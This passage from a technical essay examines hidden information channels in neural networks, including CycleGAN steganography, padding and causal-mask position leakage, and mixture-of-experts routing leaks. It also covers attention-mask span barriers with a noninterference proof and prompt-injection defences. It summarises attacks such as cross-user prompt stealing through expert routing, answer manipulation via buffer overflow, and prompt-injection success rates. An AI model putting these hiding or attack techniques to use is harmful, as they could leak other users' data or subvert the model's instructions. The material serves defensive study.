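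They did not determine how the cheating worked, but it plausibly relied on the normalisation statistics. A query and its key were normalised with the same 31 other photographs, while keys from earlier batches were normalised with different ones. If the group's statistics left a recognisable trace in every output, the networks could find the right key by matching traces, without using the picture's content.

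Kaiming He and colleagues fixed the problem by shuffling the second network's photographs before distributing them to the GPUs, and restoring the order afterwards. A query and its key then got their statistics from different groups. Photographs on the same GPU could still affect each other through this channel, but it no longer helped to identify the right key.

Other researchers found the same cheating in their own contrastive methods. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists several remedies, including computing the statistics across all GPUs and using moving averages instead of the current batch's statistics. Another remedy is layer normalisation, which uses only the activations of a single example and so removes the path between examples. These problems arise during training. Once a model is in use, batch normalisation usually relies on averages stored during training, so one user's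 image does not affect another's.

### Faint signals in generated images

The map in the next experiment is much like the bill that Lampson's service sends to its owner, because it has a legitimate purpose and also has room for a hidden message. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a system called CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks judge whether the results look like real maps and photographs. Training also penalises the system when a round trip fails to recover the original image:

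‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

This penalty is supposed to make F keep the photograph's information in the visible contents of the map. But many photographs match the same map, differing for example in the colour of a roof or the location of a tree, so a map that shows only what maps normally show doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph.

Chu and colleagues noticed that a system that turned photographs into maps and back could recover details that seemed to be missing from the maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. When they increased the contrast of the map, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty.

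They then added noise to the maps. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, varying over several pixels, did much less damage. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint, fine pattern rather than in the visible map.

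The pattern also behaved like a code. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into the photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Each change extended well beyond the tree's location, although G could reconstruct the tree without the distant pixels.

Both networks contributed to the code. Chu and colleagues could make G produce a photograph of their choice by altering almost any map very slightly, and the alteration they needed became smaller as training went on. So G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while F was learning to write them. The round-trip penalty rewarded both behaviors, although nobody had designed either.

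Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra image channel to hold whatever the visible map could not, so that F would no longer have to hide it, but they left testing this to later work. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) instead removed the high frequencies from images that CycleGAN had generated for the analysis of cell nuclei. This suppresses the hidden signal but also removes real fine detail, such as spots inside the nuclei, which that application did not need. Training could in principle still find a way to hide information in the lower frequencies.

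### Position from image borders

A convolutional network can pick up where things are in an image from the image's border, even though each layer applies the same small filter everywhere. A filter centred on a pixel at the edge needs neighbours that do not exist, so designers usually surround the image with zeros, a technique called zero padding.

Take a row of seven identical pixels and a filter that adds each value to its two neighbours, with zeros beyond both ends:

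| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| After three layers | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

After three layers, each value gives the distance to the nearest end, although the image contains no information about position. A filter with different weights on the left and right could also distinguish the two ends. Without padding, the row would get shorter at each layer, but all its values would stay equal.

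Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for this effect in two common photograph classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152. One clue was that slightly cropping an image changed which part of it another network picked as most noticeable, even though the objects looked the same. Islam and colleagues used a technique called probing: they froze the classifiers' weights and trained a small extra layer, with no padding of its own, to predict horizontal position from their activations.

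On natural photographs, the correlation between predicted and true position was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152. It was 0.012 when the extra layer received only the photograph. On all-white images the correlations rose to 0.873 and 0.994, which rules out clues such as the sky usually being at the top. Islam and colleagues traced the information to zero padding. A larger study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), found that networks without padding did not encode position, and that position information could improve or worsen results depending on the task.

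A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. The change in answers after cropping is some evidence that it does, though cropping also removes part of the image.

### The repair of StyleGAN3

Image generators give clearer evidence that networks use these channels, because the effect is visible. When StyleGAN2, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, produced a smooth sequence of a moving face, fine details such as hair tended to stay at the same pixels while the face moved. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) found that the network was getting pixel coordinates from several unintended sources: image borders, random noise added separately at each pixel, positional encodings, and aliasing.

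Aliasing occurs when a grid of pixels is too coarse for the detail in a signal, which leaves traces of the grid in the image. If a network enlarges a 4 × 4 image to 8 × 8 by repeating each pixel, later layers can distinguish odd pixels from even ones. Every later enlargement adds another such clue to position, and together the clues are enough to reconstruct exact coordinates. Better enlargement methods make the clues fainter, but Karras and colleagues found that training could amplify even very faint ones. Functions such as ReLU add to the aliasing by creating edges too sharp for the grid to represent properly.

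Their test resembles noninterference, with position as the restricted input. They shifted the generator's input and compared the result with what they got by generating the picture first and shifting it afterwards. If the generator has no access to pixel coordinates, the two pictures should be the same. The score is in decibels, and every 20 decibels means a tenfold smaller difference. Karras and colleagues repaired the generator one step at a time, and these are the main steps:

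| Version | Shift score (dB) | Image error (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with an input that can be shifted | 16.23 | 4.79 |
| Noise at each pixel removed | 15.81 | 4.54 |
| Generator simplified | 19.47 | 5.21 |
| Borders and enlargement repaired | 24.62 | 6.02 |
| ReLU-type functions filtered | 30.60 | 6.35 |
| Filters made stricter | 43.90 | 4.78 |
| Finished version, StyleGAN3-T | 63.01 | 4.62 |

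The typical difference between the two pictures fell from about 15% of the brightness range to 0.07%. Removing the noise did not improve the score, presumably because the other sources were enough to supply the coordinates. Closing some of the channels also made the pictures worse for a while, raising their FID (a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones). A designer who had stopped after the fifth version might have concluded that good pictures required the leak.

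Karras and colleagues dealt with the borders by making the network work on a slightly larger image than it needed. They reduced aliasing by using much stronger filters and applying ReLU-type functions at a temporarily higher resolution. In their theory this removes the leak completely, but only with ideal filters. Real filters are approximations, so repairs of this kind only weaken a channel that deleting an edge from the computation graph would remove. In the version that also handles rotation, doubling the temporary resolution again raised the score from 66.65 to 74.21 and more than doubled the computing time.

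### Position from the causal mask

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. The mask prevents a model from reading the word it is supposed to predict. Apart from the mask, attention takes no account of order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, a set of numbers that indicates where each token is.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with and without positional encodings, each with 1.3 billion weights, on a large collection of English text. They compared the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. The model without an encoding reached 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a model with a learned encoding and 12.51 for the best of the other encodings.

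Haviv and colleagues trained probes to predict each token's position from the model's activations. The first layer contained no information about position, but by the middle of the network the probes did about as well as on the model with a learned encoding. The model also relied on word order. Shuffling the tokens before the one to be predicted raised the average loss from about 4 to about 11.

They suspected that the mask reveals position, because the number of tokens that a position can read depends on where it is. Suppose that the first token has the value 1 in some feature, every other token has 0, and attention takes a plain average. The first four positions then get 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Without a mask, every position would average over the whole sequence and get the same number.

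To test this, they trained models that fill in missing words and have no causal mask. Perplexity was 4.06 with a learned position encoding and 147.18 without one. So the causal mask, which blocks information about later tokens, also gives the model information about position. This side effect is harmless here, and even useful, because nobody wanted to keep position out of the model.

This channel does not depend on training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models Without Positional Embeddings* (2023) describes probes that recovered position from a causal transformer with random weights and random inputs. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) connects the effect to the similarity of nearby tokens' activations.

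### Experts with limited room

A mixture of experts saves computation by sending each token to only a few of its sub-networks, called experts. A router scores every expert for each token. In token choice, one of the most common methods, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts. Since the router computes these scores from the token's own activations, the choice creates no new path between tokens.

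Left to itself, though, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes. The other experts then get little training, and the hardware that holds the popular ones becomes overloaded. Designers have tried to even out the load in several ways:

- They can add a penalty for imbalance to the loss. If the penalty is too weak it does little, and if it is too strong it makes the model worse at its main task.
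- They can limit how many tokens each expert accepts, and drop the excess or send it elsewhere. A dropped token skips the expert and goes on to the next layer.
- They can reverse the choice, so that each expert picks the tokens with the highest scores for it. This method, expert choice, gives every expert exactly the same load.

The second and third methods make tokens compete for places in an expert, which are limited like space on a disk. Gligor calls this kind of channel a resource-exhaustion channel, because the sender uses up the resource and the receiver detects this by trying to get some. The channel is also an implicit flow, since one token's activations can determine which computation another token goes through.

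Suppose two requests of two tokens each share a batch. The router picks the same expert for all four tokens, but that expert accepts only two, in order of arrival. The first request's tokens take both places, so the second request is processed differently than it would have been alone.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that this can change an answer. They limited each expert in Mixtral, an openly available mixture of experts, to 38 tokens from a batch of 96. An even load would have been 24 tokens per expert. With suitable text in the rest of the batch, the model's most likely answer to 1 + 1 changed from 2 to 1. They described this as a toy setting, in which the attacker controlled the rest of the batch and its order. The standard version of Mixtral has no such limit and was not affected.

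Removing the limit eliminates the dependence but uses more memory and slows the model. Hayes and colleagues also found that their attack failed when they raised the limit to 48 tokens or randomised the order of the batch. These two measures make the channel harder to use, but tokens can still displace one another whenever an expert fills up.

Expert choice can also reveal what another user wrote. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words from another request in the same batch by observing how that request affected the routing of their own. They used two layers of Mixtral with its routing changed to expert choice, and assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch and could repeat the request many times. They considered the attack infeasible against real systems at the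 time. They mainly recommended keeping different users' data independent within a batch, as token choice without a limit does.

### How much later tokens could reveal

Expert choice causes another problem within a single text. If an expert compares all the tokens in a passage before choosing, later tokens affect which experts process earlier ones. During training, those later tokens include the token the model is supposed to predict. The causal mask does not prevent this, because it controls only attention.

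Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, estimated how much information the routing could carry. Suppose a layer has N experts and T tokens, and each token goes to K experts on average. Each expert then picks KT/N of the T tokens. Counting the possible picks for all N experts, taking the logarithm to get bits, and dividing by T gives the capacity per token:

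I = (N/T) × log₂ (number of ways to pick KT/N tokens out of T)

Wang and colleagues showed that this is more than

K × log₂((1 − R)/R), where R = K/N

With 16 experts and 2 experts per token, R is 1/8, and the formula gives 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits per layer. A model with nine such layers could carry more than 50 bits per token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes only 15 bits, so this is more than enough to reveal the next token. The simplified formula also underestimates the capacity, since the full count for a long text is about 8.7 bits per layer, or 78 bits over nine layers.

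These numbers measure how many routings are possible. The routing also depends on the token itself and on earlier tokens, so later tokens control only part of it. The model would still have to learn to read the message.

To avoid the leak, Wang and colleagues kept token choice and added a number, called a bias, to each expert's scores when selecting experts. After each batch, they slightly lowered the biases of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones. The biases depended only on previous batches, because using the current text's load would have let later tokens affect earlier ones again. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights got slightly better perplexity with this method than with a penalty for imbalance. The company DeepSeek then used the method in its large language model DeepSeek-V3, as *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts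 Models* (2025) notes.

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed another solution, in which each expert has a threshold based on a moving average of scores in earlier batches and accepts any token that scores above it. The threshold is fixed while a batch runs, so tokens do not compete. Different tokens can still get different amounts of computation, an advantage shared with expert choice. In a model with 2.4 billion weights, the loss was 0.067 lower than with token choice. But Sun and colleagues also capped the number of tokens per expert to keep their GPUs from running out of memory, and tokens compete again whenever such a cap takes effect.

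The same problem has reappeared in newer designs. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) discusses models that send some tokens through the same layers several times. If the router chooses which tokens get another pass by comparing them with each other, information from later tokens leaks into the decision. Setting each token's number of passes from its own activations avoids this leak.

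Expert choice is still used where looking ahead is allowed. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that refine all the words of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Tokens competed for places in these models, and at the first layer with experts, 20% to 32% of them were not picked by any of the experts that choose, although shared experts still processed every token. Later words may affect earlier ones in such a model, but users would still need separate pools of tokens to keep their requests apart.

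### When training leaves a channel open but unused

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training uses the leak from later tokens. They used expert choice to train a model with 2 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and varied the size of the pool from which experts picked tokens. With pools of 512 tokens, the loss was about 10% below normal. Pools of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens produced no such drop. When they shuffled tokens between pools, so that a token no longer competed with the tokens that followed it, the drop disappeared.

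This is good evidence that the model had learned to use the channel, because after the shuffling the experts still picked from pools of the same size and only the usefulness of the other tokens changed. He and colleagues used the same kind of intervention for batch normalisation. In both experiments, tokens or photographs could still affect each other after the shuffling, but the effect no longer helped with the task, and the signs of cheating went away. These two results are the best support for the claim that a channel can stay unused when using it does not lower the loss.

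The results with larger pools count against the other claim. Wang's formula gives the same capacity per token for any pool size, and a model that could read the next word from its routing would have a lower loss. Yet with a pool of 2,048 tokens, there was no visible sign that the model had learned to do this. Each token has less influence on the outcome in a larger pool, so the signal may have been too weak to learn. The model could also have used the channel too little for the effect to be noticed.

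Sun and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. They trained models with expert choice and evaluated them with fixed thresholds, which give no access to later tokens. With pools of about 2,000 tokens, the loss was 2.874 in training and 2.910 in evaluation, while with pools of about 512,000 it was 2.840 and 2.843. The larger gap for small pools would be expected if the model had learned to rely on later tokens, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) says happens with expert choice. But Sun and colleagues attributed the gap to noise, because a small pool gives an unreliable estimate of the right threshold. They did not run a shuffled comparison that could separate the two explanations. The small pools also had the higher training loss, so they did not show the unusually low loss that Wang and colleagues had seen.

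The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the first claim. Gradient descent often uses channels that lower the loss, including very faint ones that no designer had noticed, but it does not reliably find all of them. The known cases probably exaggerate how often it finds them. Researchers noticed the dots on the roof and the hair stuck to the screen because training had used those channels, and they had much less reason to look for channels that training had not used.

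People can still use a channel that training ignores. Language models normally learn to continue one text at a time, and the unrelated texts in a batch are little help in predicting how it continues, so a model gains almost nothing in training by using a path between them. Mixtral could not have learned to use the path at all, because Hayes, Yona and their colleagues added the limit and the expert choice after it had finished training. One user's request could still affect another's.

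## Can an attention mask keep part of a prompt from affecting the rest?

An attention mask can completely stop one passage of a prompt from affecting the rest, whatever the model's weights, as long as attention is the only route between positions. The causal mask already stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones through attention. A second mask can stop a marked passage, or span, such as a web page or a confidential paragraph, from affecting the text outside it. The span stays in the prompt, but no position outside it can attend to it. Many models, and the software that runs them, have other routes between positions, and the designer has to close each one separately.

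### Why the mask uses minus infinity

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each position from that position's own activations: a query, a key and a value. Position i compares its query with the key of each position j to get a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of the values:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

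Here d is the length of the query. To stop i from attending to j, the mask replaces the score sᵢⱼ with −∞. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the weight is exactly 0. The blocked token also drops out of the sum in the denominator, so it has no effect on the other weights.

Suppose that two permitted tokens have scores of 2 and 1. The table shows the weight on a third token, which belongs to the span:

| Span token's score | No mask | Score lowered by 10 | Score replaced by −∞ |
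|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.42 | 0 |

Lowering the score by 10 seems to block attention to the token in the first row, but in the second row the token still gets 42% of the attention. A mask value of −∞ gives the token no attention, whatever its original score.

The layer also has to apply the mask before softmax. If it computed the weights first and then set the span token's weight to 0, the permitted tokens would keep weights that the span token had already reduced. The first permitted token would have a weight of 0.047 in the first row and about 0.00005 in the second, so its weight would reveal the span token's score.

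The computation graph still contains an edge from the span to the other positions, so a checker that only combines labels would reject the mask, just as it rejects a × 0. But the mask's −∞ is a constant that no input can change, so we can treat the edge as missing in a proof. This assumes that the span's activations stay finite, because in computer arithmetic zero times infinity is an error value.

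### The proof

Take two prompts that are identical except for the content of the span, which has the same length and position in both. The mask stops every position outside the span from reading any position inside it, at every layer. Russinovich proves by induction that all the activations outside the span are then the same for both prompts:

1. Before the first layer, each position's activations depend only on its own token and position. Outside the span, these are the same in both prompts.
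2. Suppose that all the outside activations are the same after some layer. In the next layer, an outside position computes its query from its own activations and reads keys and values only from other outside positions. All of these are the same in both prompts, so attention gives the same result.
3. The rest of the layer handles each position separately, including normalisation, which in a transformer normally uses the activations of one position at a time. The outside activations are therefore the same after this layer too, and the argument repeats until the last one.

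The model generates its answer from positions outside the span, so the probabilities of the first new token are the same for both prompts. That token is added to the prompt outside the span, so the same argument applies to the next token.

It isn't enough to stop only the answer from reading the span. Suppose that a prompt consists of the tokens A, S, B and C, where S is the span and the answer starts from C. In these tables, a 1 means that the token on the left can read the token above:

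```
Mask stops A, B and C        Mask stops only C
from reading S               from reading S

     A  S  B  C                   A  S  B  C
A    1  0  0  0              A    1  0  0  0
S    1  1  0  0              S    1  1  0  0
B    1  0  1  0              B    1  1  1  0
C    1  0  1  1              C    1  0  1  1
```

Multiplying each table by itself counts the paths through two layers. In the first table, the entry for C and S stays 0 no matter how many layers the model has. In the second table, it becomes 1 because B attends to S in the first layer and C attends to B in the next.

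### Tests on ten models

Russinovich added this barrier to ten openly available models with between 0.5 billion and 120 billion weights, and ran four tests on each:

- Replacing the span's content with other text of the same length must leave every activation outside the span identical to the last bit.
- The total attention from outside the span to inside it must be exactly zero.
- A document without a span must produce exactly the same activations as it does without the barrier.
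- The model must be unable to answer questions about facts that appear only in the span. Without the barrier, models answered 8 out of 8 such questions correctly. With it they answered none, and replied "unknown".

All ten models passed. In another example, the marked span of a news article included the statement that a type of breathing machine could cost more than $6,000. When asked about the cost, the unmodified model gave this figure, and the model with the barrier answered that the document did not state it. The barrier covers only the marked text, so when an article gave the $60 million cost of a stadium both inside and outside the span, the model with the barrier still reported it.

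The proof establishes noninterference for every possible text, but only for a system that meets its conditions. The tests, which used eight questions and a limited number of substitutions, could not establish that themselves. They check whether a particular model on particular hardware meets the proof's conditions. The bit-for-bit comparison is by far the most demanding test, since it can detect effects much too small to change an answer.

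### Routes that the mask does not close

The proof holds the span's length fixed because every later token's position depends on it. Russinovich suggests padding spans to a few standard lengths, so that the length no longer depends on the content. The barrier does not hide the span's existence, and probes could almost always locate it. A tokenizer can merge characters from both sides of the span's boundary into one token, which would let the span's content change a token outside it. Russinovich therefore keeps the markers outside the blocked region and separates them from the text with spaces. An attacker who knows the closing marker could end the span early by writing that marker inside it, so the software has to remove such markers or choose unpredictable ones.

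Five of the ten models have recurrent components, which no attention mask affects. Their running state h changes at each position:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at position t. Once the state has passed through the span, it can carry the span's content to every later position. Russinovich's solution is to compute the state a second time as if the span's inputs were absent, and use this version for the positions outside the span. One such model, trained to ignore marked text but without the barrier, attended much less to marked spans than to other text. It still retrieved 46% of the facts hidden in them, and Russinovich concluded that these facts had arrived through the recurrent state.

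Information can also get past a mask through stored keys and values. A model generating text saves the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Servers often reuse them for other requests that begin with the same text. Suppose two users' requests begin with the same document, but only the first user may see a certain span of it. During the first request, the tokens after the span attend to it, so their keys and values contain information about it. If the server reuses those keys and values for the second request, masking the span does not remove that information. Russinovich recommends either keeping a separate cache for each group of users with the same permissions or computing the stored keys and values under the same mask that will apply when the server uses them.

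### Rounding that depends on the batch

The proof shows that two results are equal in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If the computer adds the first two numbers and the last two separately, it gets 1,000 and 8, and their sum rounds to 1,010.

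Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how other people's requests can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. When a batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can do a whole sum for a different request. When the batch is small, the kernel may split each sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle. A user's answer can then depend on how busy the server is, even if the model always picks the most likely token. In the lab's own test, as reported in lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, and fixing the order of the additions made all the outputs identical.

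Factors other than batch size also matter. *Detent* (2026) describes how the software also chooses settings for attention, experts and communication between GPUs based on the batch's contents. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists the reuse of stored prefixes as another reason repeated requests get different outputs. According to *Vosti* (2026), fixing the kernels is not enough if the scheduler divides a prompt differently or the cache supplies different stored values.

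Thinking Machines Lab does not regard this as information leaking between requests, since an answer depends on the size of the batch and not on what other users wrote. That view is reasonable for most purposes, but if the number or length of other people's requests is secret, the dependence on batch size violates strict noninterference. The proofs by Küchler and colleagues would not reveal this dependence, because a model's graph does not record the order of additions inside an operator. The channel probably carries little information and would be hard to read on a busy server.

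For the span barrier, the risk is smaller in most models. Changing the span's content without changing its length doesn't change the batch size, so the order of additions normally stays the same. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because the content of the span's tokens determines which experts process them, and so how many tokens each expert handles at once. This could change the rounding for tokens outside the span that use the same experts. This is likely one reason gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model, passed the bit-for-bit test only when Russinovich ran every expert on every token, which removes the main computational advantage of such a model.

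Keeping the order of additions the same for every batch also takes time. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput drop of up to 52% for Llama-3 models when the serving program SGLang runs in its deterministic mode. *CoRun* (2026) measured slower matrix multiplication and attention with batch-invariant kernels, and proposes padding batches so that a server can go back to faster kernels. *Detent* instead keeps the information the software uses to choose its kernels constant, and reports speeds close to normal.

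### Models trained to ignore a span

Training a model to ignore marked text might seem a simpler way to get the same result. Russinovich tested six models trained this way, and they behaved almost the same as models with the barrier. They retrieved none of the facts in the marked text, and a language model judge found no more trace of that text in their answers than in those of models with the barrier.

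A more sensitive test still showed a difference. Russinovich replaced the spans in 40 documents with random tokens and measured how much the scores for the next token changed, added up over the whole vocabulary. The table gives the median change for three of the models:

| Model | Unmodified | Trained to ignore the span | With the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,600,000 | 67,000 | 0 |
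| Qwen3-Coder-80B | 190,000 | 14,000 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 310,000 | 19,000 | 0 |

Training reduced the effect of the span by a factor of 14 to 23, but the span still changed every trained model's scores on all 40 documents. The trained models therefore still compute with the span, and keeping it out of their answers depends on what they learned. This does not mean that anyone could recover the span from an answer. However, one model that had learned to ignore marked passages in news articles reproduced 61% of the marked passages in computer code word for word. The barrier's mask, by contrast, works the same way whatever the text is about.

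### A proof that does not match its mask

In *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, Gupta (2025) extended masking from one span to a ranking of sources. Gupta's system, Contextual Integrity Verification, gives every token a trust level. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, has the highest level, followed by the user, tools, documents and web pages. A cryptographic signature on each token prevents an attacker from forging a higher level.

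According to the central theorem, if a token p has lower trust than a token q, the activations at q after the last layer do not depend on p. A web page therefore could not affect how the model processes a user's message. The proof is an induction like the one above, and it requires the attention weight from q to p to be zero, which means that trusted positions must not attend to untrusted ones.

The mask that Gupta prints is:

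Mᵢⱼ = 0 if Tᵢ ≥ Tⱼ

Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if Tᵢ < Tⱼ

The model adds Mᵢⱼ to the score with which position i reads position j, and T is the trust level. This mask blocks reading when the reader has lower trust than the text, which is the opposite of what the proof requires. In Gupta's examples, the system prompt has a trust level of 100, the user 80 and a web page 20:

| Reader | Text | Needed for the theorem | Printed mask |
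|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Web page | Blocked | Allowed |
| Web page | System prompt | Allowed | Blocked |

If a user's message comes after a web page, the mask as printed lets the message's tokens attend to the page, and the theorem fails. Putting the message first would protect it, but only because of the causal mask.

The mask as printed protects secrecy instead of integrity, since it keeps trusted text from reaching untrusted positions. Gupta names both as goals. If a mask enforced both, each token could read only text at its own trust level, so the model could not combine a question with a document. Gupta prints the rule in this direction twice, but the mistake may be only in the formulas, and the code may apply the mask in the correct direction.

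Reversing the mask would repair the theorem, but the theorem would still not protect the answer. In Gupta's system, a generated token takes the lowest trust level of anything in its history, so if a prompt contains a web page at trust level 20, the answer's tokens are also at level 20. The theorem protects only tokens with more trust than the page, and the reversed mask lets the answer's tokens attend to the page. At most, the theorem might cover the answer's first token, which the model computes at the last position of the prompt. Russinovich similarly objects that this system still attends to untrusted text when it generates text. With the mask as printed, an answer at level 20 could attend to the web page but not to the user's question or the system prompt.

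The theorem also requires the mask in every layer. Gupta describes replacing 20 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. If the other 12 kept ordinary attention, information could cross between trust levels there.

In Gupta's experiments, none of 346 attack prompts succeeded against the masked model, while about half succeeded against the unprotected one. This result is evidence about those prompts and the code that ran them, but it cannot show that the theorem covers the answer. With a softer mask, 1.2% of attacks succeeded.

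### Learning to read without obeying

An assistant has to read a web page to summarise it. Two designs from 2026 therefore let untrusted text into the computation and train the model not to follow instructions in it. In both, the application labels each token with its source, and an attacker cannot change the labels through the wording of the text. Both designs alter the attention scores according to the labels, but only by finite amounts, so the labels never block attention completely.

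Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, sort tokens into four groups: the system prompt, the model's own output, the user's input together with other permitted text, and untrusted text. The model adds a learned list of numbers for the group to each token's initial activations. It also adds a number from a four-by-four table B to every attention score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + B(group of i, group of j)

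The table starts with a large negative number wherever the model's output or the user's text attends to untrusted text, and training then adjusts it. Covering the user's text as well blocks the indirect route that token B provided in the earlier example.

On four sets of attacks, Llama-3-8B followed the injected instruction in 17% to 33% of cases without a defence and in less than 1% with this one. Zhang and colleagues also tried two attacks that use the model's weights to search for effective text. The defence reduced their success rates from 50.71% to 1.44% and from 48.44% to 1.56%. Setting the table B to zero in the trained model raised the success rate of ordinary attacks to between 68% and 90%, so the defence depends mostly on B.

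These results depend on unusually precise labels. In the training examples, and in the held-out test examples made the same way, only the injected instruction was labelled untrusted, while the useful data around it counted as permitted. A real application can identify a web page as coming from outside, but not which sentence in it is the attack. It would have to label the whole page untrusted, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress the page's useful content too.

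Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tried to keep untrusted content usable. A transformer layer contains many attention heads, which compute their own attention weights and can specialise in different tasks. Shilov and colleagues gave each head its own learned gates, so that a head that helps the model follow instructions can give less weight to untrusted text while others still attend to it. A gate adds log σ(g) to the score, where g is a learned number and σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies the token's share of attention by σ(g) before softmax scales the shares to add up to 1. Training changes only these gates, which amount to 46,080 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights.

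They tested the gates against RL-Hammer, an attack in which a language model learns by trial and error to write effective injections. They compared them with SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions. The table gives the success rate of the best attacker in each case:

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
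| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The attacks' low success rates against the gates may partly reflect how the attackers were trained. An attacker trained against the gated version of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. The best attacks on the gated models came from attackers trained against SecAlign. A different attack, which used the model's weights, did succeed half the time against the gates, though it needed about three times as much computation to reach that rate as it did against the undefended model.

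The gates preserved most of the models' abilities. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 67% on a difficult multiple-choice test, compared with 68% without gates. But on AgentDyn, which tests agents in changing situations, Llama-3.3-70B completed 18% of tasks with gates and 34% without them when there was no attack.

Neither design gives noninterference. A gate of 0.1 has the same effect as lowering a score by 2.3, so a token whose score rises by 2.3 regains its original influence. An attacker may not be able to find text that does this in enough heads to change the model's behaviour, but only experiments can show how hard that is. Shilov and colleagues accept that testing against a finite set of attacks cannot establish security. A large enough penalty would make the attention weight round to exactly zero on a real computer, but the model could then no longer read the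 text.

### What the barrier costs

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that untrusted text enters the computation behind a model's decision, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, if the positions that determine the decision give that text any attention. Such a model, they argue, cannot guarantee that its decisions depend only on what the text means, and not on how an attacker has encoded it. A model without this guarantee might still resist nearly every attack. They exclude hard masks from the result, because a hard mask does separate trusted text from untrusted text. But they point out that forbidding all influence from untrusted text would rule out ordinary question answering.

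Under noninterference, changing the span never changes the answer, so the answer cannot contain anything learned from the span. Russinovich recommends the barrier when this is the aim. A law firm could use one assistant for several clients and block the files that a particular request must not draw on. A document could keep a password or a medical detail that its human readers need but the model does not. Even then, deleting the text before the model receives it is simpler if one trusted program can do it. The barrier is more useful when the document has to stay intact, or when different requests are allowed to use different parts of it.

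The barrier does not help a user who wants a summary of an untrusted page. Russinovich points such users to designs that divide the work between two models, so that software outside the models can control what the untrusted text affects.

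## Can a channel be held to the meaning it was given?

Closing a channel is too strict when one part of a network needs something from another. The designer may instead want to limit the channel to certain facts, so that a number labelled "bone spur" holds information about bone spurs and nothing else. Concept bottleneck models are the best-known attempt at this. Their wiring forces everything through the labelled numbers, but it cannot guarantee that the numbers hold only what their labels describe.

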